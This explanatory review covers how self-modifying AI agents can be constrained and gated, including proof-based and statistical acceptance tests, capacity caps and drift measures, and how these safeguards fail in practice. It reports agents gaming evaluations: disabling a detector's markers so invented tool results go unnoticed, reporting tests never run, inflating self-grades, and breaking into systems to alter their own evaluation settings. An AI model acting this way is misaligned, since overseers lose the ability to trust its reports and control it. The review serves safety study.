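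Fixed tests suit a self-modifying agent in one respect, because they still apply however much the agent changes. But they cover only its actions on outside systems, so they don't check for a misleading lesson in its memory or a change to its weights. Keeping those safe requires tests on the self-modifications themselves.

### Why masking differs from rescaling

A language model writes an action one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it cannot easily compare all possible actions before it starts. Cao and colleagues therefore propose *masking*, in which the software blocks every token that would lead to a forbidden action at each step, and the model chooses among the rest. Masking can give very different results from the rescaling formula, although they present it as a way to implement that formula.

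Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. Without constraints, it starts its command with "delete" 90% of the time and "compress" 10% of the time. Only 10% of its delete commands are permitted, because the others name files that the company needs. All its compress commands are permitted. Permitted delete commands have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and permitted compress commands have a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives "delete" a probability of 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

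| First word | Unrestricted | After rescaling | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 90% | 47% | 90% |
| Compress | 10% | 53% | 10% |

Masking can't block the word "delete" because some permitted commands begin with it. The agent still chooses "delete" 90% of the time, and the mask then limits it to the few permitted deletions.

Both methods produce only permitted commands, so the difference would not matter much if the tests were perfect. Suppose that half of the permitted deletions are harmful and the tests should have caught them. The probability of a harmful deletion is then 24% under rescaling and 45% under masking. Masking pushes the agent into the small permitted part of a mostly forbidden option, which makes it more likely to choose a command that the tests wrongly permit.

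A developer can get exact rescaling by having the model write complete commands and discarding each one that fails until one passes, which takes about five attempts on average in this example. This looks much like the after-the-fact filtering that Cao and colleagues reject as fragile. They object that a filter has to anticipate every possible violation, but the tests that define their permitted set have to do that too.

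### Hard limits and penalties

A designer can forbid an action with a hard limit or subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes it. If the penalty is 0.5, breaking the rule is not worthwhile for a gain of 0.4 but is for a gain of 0.6, whereas a hard limit applies however large the gain is.

The right penalty is also hard to find. Some methods adjust its weight automatically during training, but Guo and colleagues describe these as unstable, slow to settle and sensitive to their settings. Zhang and colleagues studied a related approach, training a model on a weighted mixture of safety and task performance. Weights that worked well for one task often failed for another, and in some cases the acceptable ranges barely overlapped. An agent that learns from penalties also has to break a rule before it can learn not to, which may be unacceptable on a real robot or a live database.

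Penalties have some advantages over hard limits. They only require detecting a violation afterwards, while a hard limit requires a test that works in advance. Penalties can also still rank the options when every option breaks some rule. With a hard limit, the rescaling formula divides by zero in that case, so the designer has to include an action that is always permitted, such as stopping to ask a person.

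Neither approach fixes a bad rule. In the arithmetic game described earlier, Ward and colleagues penalised every hack their detector flagged, and the model switched to one the detector missed. Training inside a permitted set creates the same incentive to find actions that the tests wrongly allow.

### A hack made of permitted steps

Most of these constraints apply to one action at a time, so a multi-step hack can consist entirely of permitted actions. In the triangle example, suppose one rule requires every test to have a valid input and a correct answer, and another forbids the program from accessing the grader's files. The ten isosceles tests satisfy the first rule, and the program that always answers "true" satisfies the second, so the agent completes the hack without leaving the permitted set.

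Robots have a version of this problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ATACOM handles only single-step constraints, so a robot can make a series of safe moves and end up trapped between obstacles. In one simulation, ten obstacles circled at speeds up to the robot's maximum. The robot had their exact velocities but still failed to reach its target safely in 10% of runs. The collisions happened when several obstacles closed in and left the robot no safe action.

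The remedy is to let the constraint depend on what has already happened. An agent limited to reading 100 customer records per query can still collect 5,000 records in 50 queries. If the designer also caps the running total at 1,000, the eleventh full query fails. As with adding velocity to the rule about the wall, the constraint needs to include whatever makes the next step dangerous.

However, the designer has to know what to track. A rule that the ten tests must include both "true" and "false" answers would stop the isosceles hack, but the agent could then write nine isosceles tests and one other, with a program that answers "false" only for that one triangle. The weakness of patching is that each new rule stops only a hack that someone has thought of.

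A more general option is to limit the total cost of an episode. Fan and colleagues do this, and Liu and colleagues suggest it for long-term safety. The limit covers whole sequences, but only on average, so a limit of 1 per episode allows one episode in 100 to have a cost of 100 if the others have none. It also requires a cost measure that captures the harm.

Any constraint that depends on history needs a reliable record of that history. An agent that can edit its own memory could spread a hack over many sessions or reset the running total, so the record must be stored where the agent cannot change it.

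## How can a system check a change to itself before accepting it?

Changes to the agent itself need an acceptance gate, which checks each edit before it takes effect, because the permitted sets in the last section mostly restrict what an agent does to the outside world. The strictest gates require a mathematical proof that the edit is worthwhile, while most others require only evidence from tests.

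### From proof to action

Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the proof-based design in detail in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The designers also supply *axioms*, the formal statements from which proofs begin. These describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

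The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software and tries to prove a *target theorem* about one of them:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep the present software at time t₁)

Here u is the expected utility. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it reads in the machine's own memory, so it cannot add an invalid step. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem. If it does and there is still time before t₁, the routine changes a bit in memory from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the rewrite. Nothing else in the initial software can change that bit or start a rewrite. The rewrite may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher and the checking routine.

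A machine that keeps its present software also keeps searching, so the target theorem compares the rewrite with any better one the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine's expected utility would be 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would raise this to 110 but end the search. If the machine could expect 118 by searching a little longer, the theorem is false for this rewrite, and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite *globally optimal*, but it is optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher.

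On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber considers the objection that the theorem seems to cover only the first rewrite, after which the original proof searcher may be gone. *Gödel Machines* answers that utility includes all future reward, so a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must account for every later rewrite it makes possible.

The optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The axioms also need to be true. If they are consistent but describe the world wrongly, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

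The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and there are environments in which it never proves a target theorem at all. Some proofs may be easy, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests that this could be simple for a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding harder proofs could take far too long. The initial searcher tries many proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best such program would take, but for a program of 50 binary instructions, that multiple is about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

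### The difficulty of trusting a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an agent acts only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor may be faster or know more, so the agent can't predict each of its actions. Instead, the agent tries to reason in general terms:

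1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent cannot generally prove the second line because of Löb's theorem, which applies to any set of axioms T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. The agent can therefore prove the second line for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe without the general argument.

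Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent axioms of this strength can prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" but does not prove S. Then adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged axioms imply that T does not prove S, since S would otherwise be true. But if T does not prove S, the enlarged axioms are consistent. They therefore prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

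The agent can avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor. If the axioms T₁₀ include the statement that everything T₉ proves is true, an agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on, but the sequence ends after ten successors. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, which works against the goal of self-improvement. Some researchers hope to avoid these limits with agents that reason about probabilities instead of requiring certainty.

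Löb's theorem may prevent the machine from making many useful rewrites. To show that a new proof searcher is worth having, the machine may need to show that the new searcher will accept only good rewrites. But the only information it has in advance about those rewrites is that the new searcher will have proved them good. The theorem does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality result, which covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof.

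### Statistical evidence and an error budget

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible self-modification, whether it is an improvement. They also reviewed practical systems and found that developers have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. These can be wrong, so a system that makes many changes is more likely to misjudge at least one.

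*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the total risk of *false acceptance*, which means accepting a change that does not improve the expected score, including one that makes no difference. The system first chooses a candidate change and freezes it. The gate then compares the changed and unchanged versions on freshly drawn tasks and accepts the change only if a statistical test finds an improvement.

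An ordinary 5% test lets through at most one useless change in 20 on average. If a system tests 20 useless changes independently at that level, the chance of at least one false acceptance can reach

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Wu and colleagues instead set a 5% budget for the system's whole lifetime and give each test a share. The shares can continue forever if they shrink fast enough. For example, the kth test can have an error limit of

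αₖ = 6 × 5% / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the limits for infinitely many tests add up to exactly 5%. Another formula, 5%/[k(k + 1)], has the same total, but its first few limits are closer together.

| Test | Limit from 6 × 5%/(π²k²) | Limit from 5%/[k(k + 1)] |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 2.50% |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 0.83% |
| 3rd | 0.34% | 0.42% |
| 10th | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances on the individual tests, so it is at most 5%. This limit holds even if earlier results influence which changes the system proposes, provided that each test is valid for the candidate it examines. If the score keeps the same meaning throughout, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares of the 5%.

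One version of the test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it on the changed version in every comparison. For an error limit of α, it accepts the change once the stake reaches 1/α, which is 40 when the limit is 2.5%. If the change is no improvement, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the stake after every comparison without exceeding the error limit, whereas repeating an ordinary test until it passes would cause many more false acceptances.

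Wu and colleagues also calculate how much evidence is enough for a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons. If the true gain is μ, the error limit is α, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement, it is enough to have more than

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons. For a gain of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 10% chance of missing it, the first test needs about 9,500 comparisons at the 2.5% limit. The tenth needs about 14,700. Shrinking limits therefore raise the cost fairly slowly, while small gains raise it quickly: a gain of 0.01 needs 25 times as many comparisons as a gain of 0.05.

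### What the statistical gate achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing the area into intervals. The system could change the number of intervals, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved to within an absolute error of 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes with each gate.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
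|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening with eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Rejecting every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented the mistakes that screening alone let through, but it raised final success only slightly and required about nine times as many comparisons. The shared budget gave no advantage over separate tests. When the problems required greater accuracy, even quick screening did not wrongly accept any changes.

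In simulations with invented effects and noisy results, the shared budget reduced false acceptances from 3.35–3.95% of runs to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all of this reduction came from rejecting changes that had no effect, since separate tests had accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The shared budget also rejected more of the useful changes and led to lower final scores in all four settings. Its practical value therefore depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do, which these simulations kept small.

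Wu and colleagues also applied the gate to a neural network that classifies images. For each of two tests, they trained three continuations of the network with different learning rates and picked a candidate. The gate made 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images. In the first test, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the existing network on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. In the second test, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected the candidate. These two decisions show that the procedure works from start to finish, but they are too few to show how reliable it would be over hundreds of changes. Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results as certified improvements, because the bounds in their graphs did not justify acceptance.

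A fixed lifetime budget can also stop self-improvement. Suppose that no test result is ever more than 1,000 times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement. If the gate accepts a useless change with probability α, it accepts even an excellent one with probability at most 1,000α. Since the limits on α across all tests add up to 5%, the expected number of accepted changes over the system's life is at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A system can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests. Restarting the budget would also avoid it, but would give up the lifetime guarantee.

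### Good edits that add up to a bad learner

A check that never makes a statistical mistake can still accept a harmful series of changes if the harm does not appear in the score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how a system that accepts such changes can lose its ability to learn.

A learning algorithm chooses a predictor from a family of possible ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with predictors that answer "yes" wherever a polynomial is positive and "no" elsewhere. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so its sign can change only once, while higher degrees allow more changes. The family's *capacity*, or VC dimension, is the largest number of data points for which it can match every possible pattern of labels. Polynomials up to degree d have a capacity of d + 1. With polynomials up to degree 19, the algorithm can match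 any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so a perfect score on 20 training examples gives no reason to expect success on the next example.

Suppose the system raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. The larger family contains the smaller one, so the fit to the existing data never gets worse and often improves. Each edit looks reasonable by itself, but after enough of them, the system fits its data perfectly and predicts new cases badly.

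Wang and colleagues therefore consider the *reachable family*, which contains every predictor the agent could reach by following its own rule for changing itself. They prove that learning from this family is reliable if and only if the family's capacity is finite. Learning is reliable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get that close to the family's best predictor, whatever the distribution of the data. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough. A family with a single predictor has zero capacity, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such families may be able to reach every possible predictor.

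Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can cross this boundary by choosing each edit for its immediate gain. Their proof assumes that the agent can always find an edit that raises capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility function partly rewards capacity itself. Every such edit then looks like an improvement, so the agent keeps making them indefinitely. The reward for capacity makes the proof somewhat artificial, but they point out that an agent without that incentive can also cross the boundary if nothing limits its capacity growth.

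A short horizon is a protection in training, where it removes the agent's incentive to prepare a later hack, but it is a hazard when a system decides whether to accept edits to itself. A check with a short horizon overlooks the combined effect of many edits, even if the agent has planned nothing. MONA relies on an overseer to provide foresight, and the check needs some equivalent.

The problem extends beyond polynomials to coding agents that edit their own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between such an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A gate that keeps only the version with the highest immediate score may therefore discard one that would have led to better versions. Their alternative measure accounts for an agent's descendants.

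### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose the *Two-Gate rule* to keep a learner below the boundary. An edit must pass both a validation gate and a capacity gate.

The validation gate uses data that the agent did not train on. Let R be a predictor's true *risk*, meaning its average error on new cases, and R̂ its measured risk on the validation data. The gate accepts an edit only if

R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ)

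where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the required margin of real improvement. The capacity gate requires the new family to lie inside a larger family that the designers fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

The validation gate includes 2ε because both measurements may be wrong in the unhelpful direction. If each is within ε of the truth, then

R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

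so every accepted edit lowers the true risk by at least τ. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the measured risk must fall by at least 0.08.

This also limits the number of edits. Let R₀ be the initial risk and R* the lowest risk possible within the fixed family. After N accepted edits, the risk has fallen by at least Nτ, but it cannot have fallen by more than R₀ − R*. Therefore

N ≤ (R₀ − R*) / τ

If the risk starts at 0.30 and cannot go below 0.10, a margin of 0.02 allows at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 accepted edits. The system may stop sooner, since some edits may lower the risk by more than the margin. Once the risk reaches 0.11, no edit can pass, because it could lower the risk by at most 0.01.

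The capacity cap also supports the validation gate. The measurement error ε is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the error bound fails. The error grows with K because a larger family contains more predictors that could do well on the validation data by luck. Because the bound covers the whole fixed family, the gate can safely reuse the same data for many edits. If the designers change the family or the margin after seeing the results, they need fresh data or a method designed for repeated use.

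Switching to a different training algorithm leaves a system's capacity unchanged, while adding layers to its network or giving it a memory it can search may increase that capacity. Capacity is not the only thing that matters. Wang and colleagues show that moving a learner to a computer with too little memory can also destroy its ability to learn.

The guarantees require independent examples from an unchanging source. An agent that chooses its own tasks, or changes the world it learns from, breaks that assumption. Capacity is also hard to calculate for a language-model agent that can rewrite its tools and planning code. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than would be advisable under this theory, so a strict cap could block many good edits. Wang and colleagues accept this and argue only that the cap is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any source of data,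 not that every system without a cap will fail.

### Measuring drift from the starting point

Another approach is to compare each new version with the original and stop if it has changed too much. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a framework published in March 2026, calculate a *Goal Drift Index* from four differences between a model's original and current answers:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

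Each difference is a number that grows as the answers diverge. The difference in meaning, for example, is measured by converting each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finding the angle between the two embeddings. "Distribution" compares recent embeddings as a group with the original ones. The weights and a threshold of 0.44 were chosen using a small set of examples that people had labelled for drift.

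The framework also checks explicit constraints, such as whether code is valid and whether an answer contains invented facts. It stops the process if the model meets none of its constraints, if drift passes the threshold, or if the model seems likely to lose earlier gains. It also stops when quality has barely changed for three cycles, or after a maximum number of cycles.

Sahoo and colleagues ran the framework on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a language model.

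| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half the violations on truthfulness tasks were fabrications, and quality improved least on those tasks. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making answers more fluent may make them less accurate, and recommend stricter limits or closer human oversight for these tasks.

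These results are weak evidence that the safeguards work. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them, so nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The changes came from prompting the model to improve its answers, a mild form of self-modification. The paper also reports the convergence rate inconsistently, as both 27.5% and 91.5% of tasks.

Comparing each version with the original is sound because many small changes could otherwise pass unnoticed. But the index measures changes in answers, not goals. Adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while barely changing its structure or vocabulary, and an improved explanation may look very different from the original. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model already had bad goals, using the index would tend to preserve them.

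### Goals about changing goals

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes building the restraint into the agent's motives, whereas the gates described so far sit between a proposed change and the agent. A *metagoal* is a goal about how the agent's other goals may change.

The simplest metagoal requires each change in goals to be smaller than the one before. If G(t) stands for the agent's goals at time t, and d measures the distance between two sets of goals, the condition is

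d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

where N is a fixed period and c is less than 1. Suppose the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8. Later changes are then smaller than 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and the total, including the first, stays below

1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

The goals therefore settle, though possibly at some distance from where they started. Goertzel expects them to keep fluctuating slightly in a noisy world.

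Goertzel also describes versions in which the metagoal can change gradually, and then the distance measure too. Other versions let goals keep changing at a moderate pace. The mathematics is only a sketch, based on theorems about processes that bring different starting points closer together. The central step has a gap, because shrinking changes do not show that all starting points lead to the same result. Two agents could each make smaller and smaller changes but settle on different goals.

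Goertzel lists seven ways the argument could fail. For instance, the agent may put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare event may cause a large change, or the distance measure may leave out something important. The version that allows the distance measure to change is especially risky. If an agent's goals change by the same amount each time but it doubles its unit of measurement after each change, the recorded changes are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The metagoal then appears to be working even though the goals are changing as much as before.

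### A certified improvement can be a hack

Every gate that tests for improvement relies on some measure of it, so the gate will accept a hack that raises that measure. For example, the memory note described earlier contains an instruction for the test-writing agent to cheat by writing easy tests. With this note, the share of the agent's own tests that its programs pass rises from 0.6 to 1.0.

If that share is the utility, a Gödel machine will make the edit once it has proved the gain. The statistical gate will also detect a real gain, as will the Two-Gate rule's validation gate if it uses the same score, and the one-line programs need no extra capacity. Goertzel's metagoal doesn't count the edit as a change, because the agent's goal is still to pass its tests. SAHOO might catch the hack, but only because its designers anticipated that kind of trick and included a check for hard-coded answers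 in its programming constraints.

Requiring stronger evidence doesn't keep the hack out, because the hack really does raise the score. It can even favour the hack over a legitimate edit, since larger gains take fewer comparisons to detect. By Wu and colleagues' formula, with a 2.5% error limit and a 10% chance of missing the improvement, about 150 comparisons are enough to detect the hack's gain of 0.4, while a legitimate edit that raises the score by 0.05 needs about 9,500. A gate with 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly accept the hack and often reject the legitimate edit.

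The remedy is to score the programs on hidden tests that the agent cannot influence, as when choosing among trained versions of an agent. A statistical guarantee still covers only errors due to chance. If the hidden tests omit something important, such as security, a gate can repeatedly certify edits that make it worse.

### Who guards the gate?

All of these guarantees also assume *gate integrity*, meaning that the agent cannot weaken the gate. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the test procedure and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot rewrite or bypass. If an agent could reset the record after every test, for example, each test would have the first test's error limit of 2.5%. After 20 independent tests of useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one could be about 40% instead of at most 5%.

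An agent that seeks higher utility may have reason to remove a gate that rejects edits that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues point out that guarding the gate with a second gate leads to a regress, since the agent might weaken the second gate too. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

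The last option works only if the standard stays fixed. Suppose a gate allows any replacement that is at most 5% less strict than itself. After 14 replacements, a required margin of 0.02 could have fallen below 0.01, even though each replacement followed the rule. The gate therefore has to compare every replacement with the original standard. This is easy if the standard is a fixed number, such as the margin or the capacity cap, but approving a new gate that reasons in a different way is much harder. If the old gate requires a proof that the new one will accept only safe edits, it may run into the Löbian obstacle.

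Goertzel doubts that fixed parts or outside guards can constrain an AI of human ability or above. The AI's changeable parts may learn to work around the fixed ones, and the AI could persuade or bribe people to change the fixed ones. These are serious objections to relying on a gate to control such an AI. They apply less to systems that cannot reach the computer running the gate, although gates have also failed in practice for more ordinary reasons. Goertzel's alternative does not avoid the regress either, because an agent that can rewrite its motives can rewrite its metagoals. An agent that understood the consequences might choose to keep its metagoals, as the realistic agent protects its utility function, but this again depends on the agent's own judgement.

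In practice, the regress has to end with something the agent cannot change, such as a separate computer under human control. This also preserves any mistakes in the gate, so people need a way to correct it from outside. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to the measure or to the protected layer. If developers replaced the agent's own tests with hidden ones, they would also have to re-examine the edits that the gate had accepted under the old tests.

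## How have limits on self-modifying systems failed in practice?

The gates in the last section work only if the measure of improvement is sound and the agent is kept away from it. Since 2025, researchers have built language-model agents that rewrite their own code, memory and tools, and have seen both conditions fail.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain that these failures differ from ordinary mistakes because they can persist. Suppose two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer but saves nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A later model trained on records of the second agent's work may learn the same shortcut.

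Gong and colleagues classify this kind of harm into six overlapping forms: drifting goals, errors that build on earlier errors, contaminated experience, eroded safety rules, distorted evaluation, and unsafe habits passed to successor systems. They also list five places where the harm can persist: the agent's stored memories and tools, the model's weights, the evaluation and feedback, the hardware and basic software, and the procedure that produces further updates.

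The safeguards in the cases below failed because the system had access to the measure used to evaluate it, the constraint left something out, individually permitted changes added up, or an update made a safeguard designed for the earlier system obsolete.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with trials. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model that never changes and Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test.

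After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The gate to the archive is much looser than those in the last section. A new version only has to run and still be able to edit code, so it may score worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later. When they kept only the newest version, one bad edit made later progress harder.

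As safeguards, the researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, let them change only their own Python code, and logged every edit. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. Much of the improvement also seems genuine. The best agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, although Polyglot was not used in its development.

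### A measure that the system can reach

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a command and its output instead of running anything. In one transcript, it reported six passing tests that it had never run.

To detect imitated tool use, the agent's software added markers to the record whenever the model used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could earn up to 2 points, one for not imitating tools and another for using real tools throughout.

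The experiment ran for 150 rounds. The best honest agent scored 1.67, partly by removing invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits because it had stopped adding the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could therefore go on inventing results without being detected.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. But the detector relied on markers produced by the agent's own code, so the agent could disable the detector without seeing it. Protecting an evaluator therefore requires protecting both its code and the evidence it uses. Everitt and colleagues also distinguished between the two in their work on reward tampering.

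Hiding the detector from the agents helped somewhat, since they cheated this way more often when they could see it. But a developer who simply kept the highest-scoring agent would have kept one that cheated. The record of edits was more useful because it let people see exactly what that agent had changed.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied models that have more direct control over the measure because they grade themselves. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the tone of film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the first condition, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third,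 the model's grade was the reward.

When Llama's reward for summaries depended on the grades it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic, so a model can learn to do this and still get most answers right.

Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy when it always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most some lower amount r. An agent that inflates every grade earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step, then does whatever pays best, earns at most

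r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r for any discount factor γ, even 0, so a short horizon does not protect against this single-step hack. If honest work earns at most 0.2, for example, inflating the grade gains at least 0.8.

Taking the self-grade out of the reward helped a lot. In the summary task, the gap between the average grade and the average accuracy fell from about 0.92 to about 0.55. In the other two tasks, it was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting interpret the remaining 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence, but part of it may come from their accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward for doing so, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

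### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, much more capable agents targeted an evaluation. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot.

According to OpenAI, agents also changed the settings of their own evaluation and obtained private grading code. Attacking an evaluation isn't self-modification, but a gate that decides whether to accept a self-modification depends on the same kind of evaluator.

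If a developer had been using the evaluation to choose between versions of an agent, the altered settings could have determined which version the developer kept. Putting the grader on another computer protects it only if the agents can't get into that computer. Once agents have changed the settings, a developer can't rely on the scores until someone has compared the settings with a copy the agents couldn't reach.

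### What it costs to keep the evaluator fixed

Gong and colleagues recommend letting the system propose updates but having an outside authority control the tests, the permissions and the final decision. They add that a second evaluator is not necessarily independent, since two models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots.

A possible objection is that fixed parts hold back improvement, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve next. A *hyperagent* can rewrite that procedure too, because one editable program contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits.

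Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times for 100 rounds. The median score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, though the initial zero exaggerates the gain because it came from answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The improvement procedure also got better. When they moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, it raised the score by 0.62 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure achieved a median gain of 0. Among other things, the system had built a lasting memory and a tool for tracking its results, without instructions to do so.

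In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system evaluated them or chose which of them to develop further. In a smaller trial, Zhang and colleagues let them rewrite the selection rule, but not the evaluation.

| Rule for choosing which agents to develop | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule designed by people | 0.532 |

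With five runs each, these differences are not statistically significant, and they don't suggest that preventing the agents from changing this rule made the results worse. A fixed evaluation may hinder progress more over longer runs, since Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress may have levelled off partly because the tasks and scoring never changed.

### A constraint that leaves something out

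An evaluator can be completely secure and still favour harmful changes if it doesn't account for harm. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing the average risk of all proposed updates with that of the accepted ones. Suppose an agent proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of tasks and another in 30%, for an average of 20%. If the evaluator picks the riskier update because it completes more tasks, selection has raised the risk by ten percentage points. To calculate this figure, a developer has to keep and test the rejected updates too.

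Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that several self-improvement methods made agents better at their tasks but less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and storing the strategies it learned. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving a *workflow*, the sequence of steps in which language models handle a task. Neither process looked for harmful content or changed any model weights. The researchers then tested how often each system refused to write harmful code.

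| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

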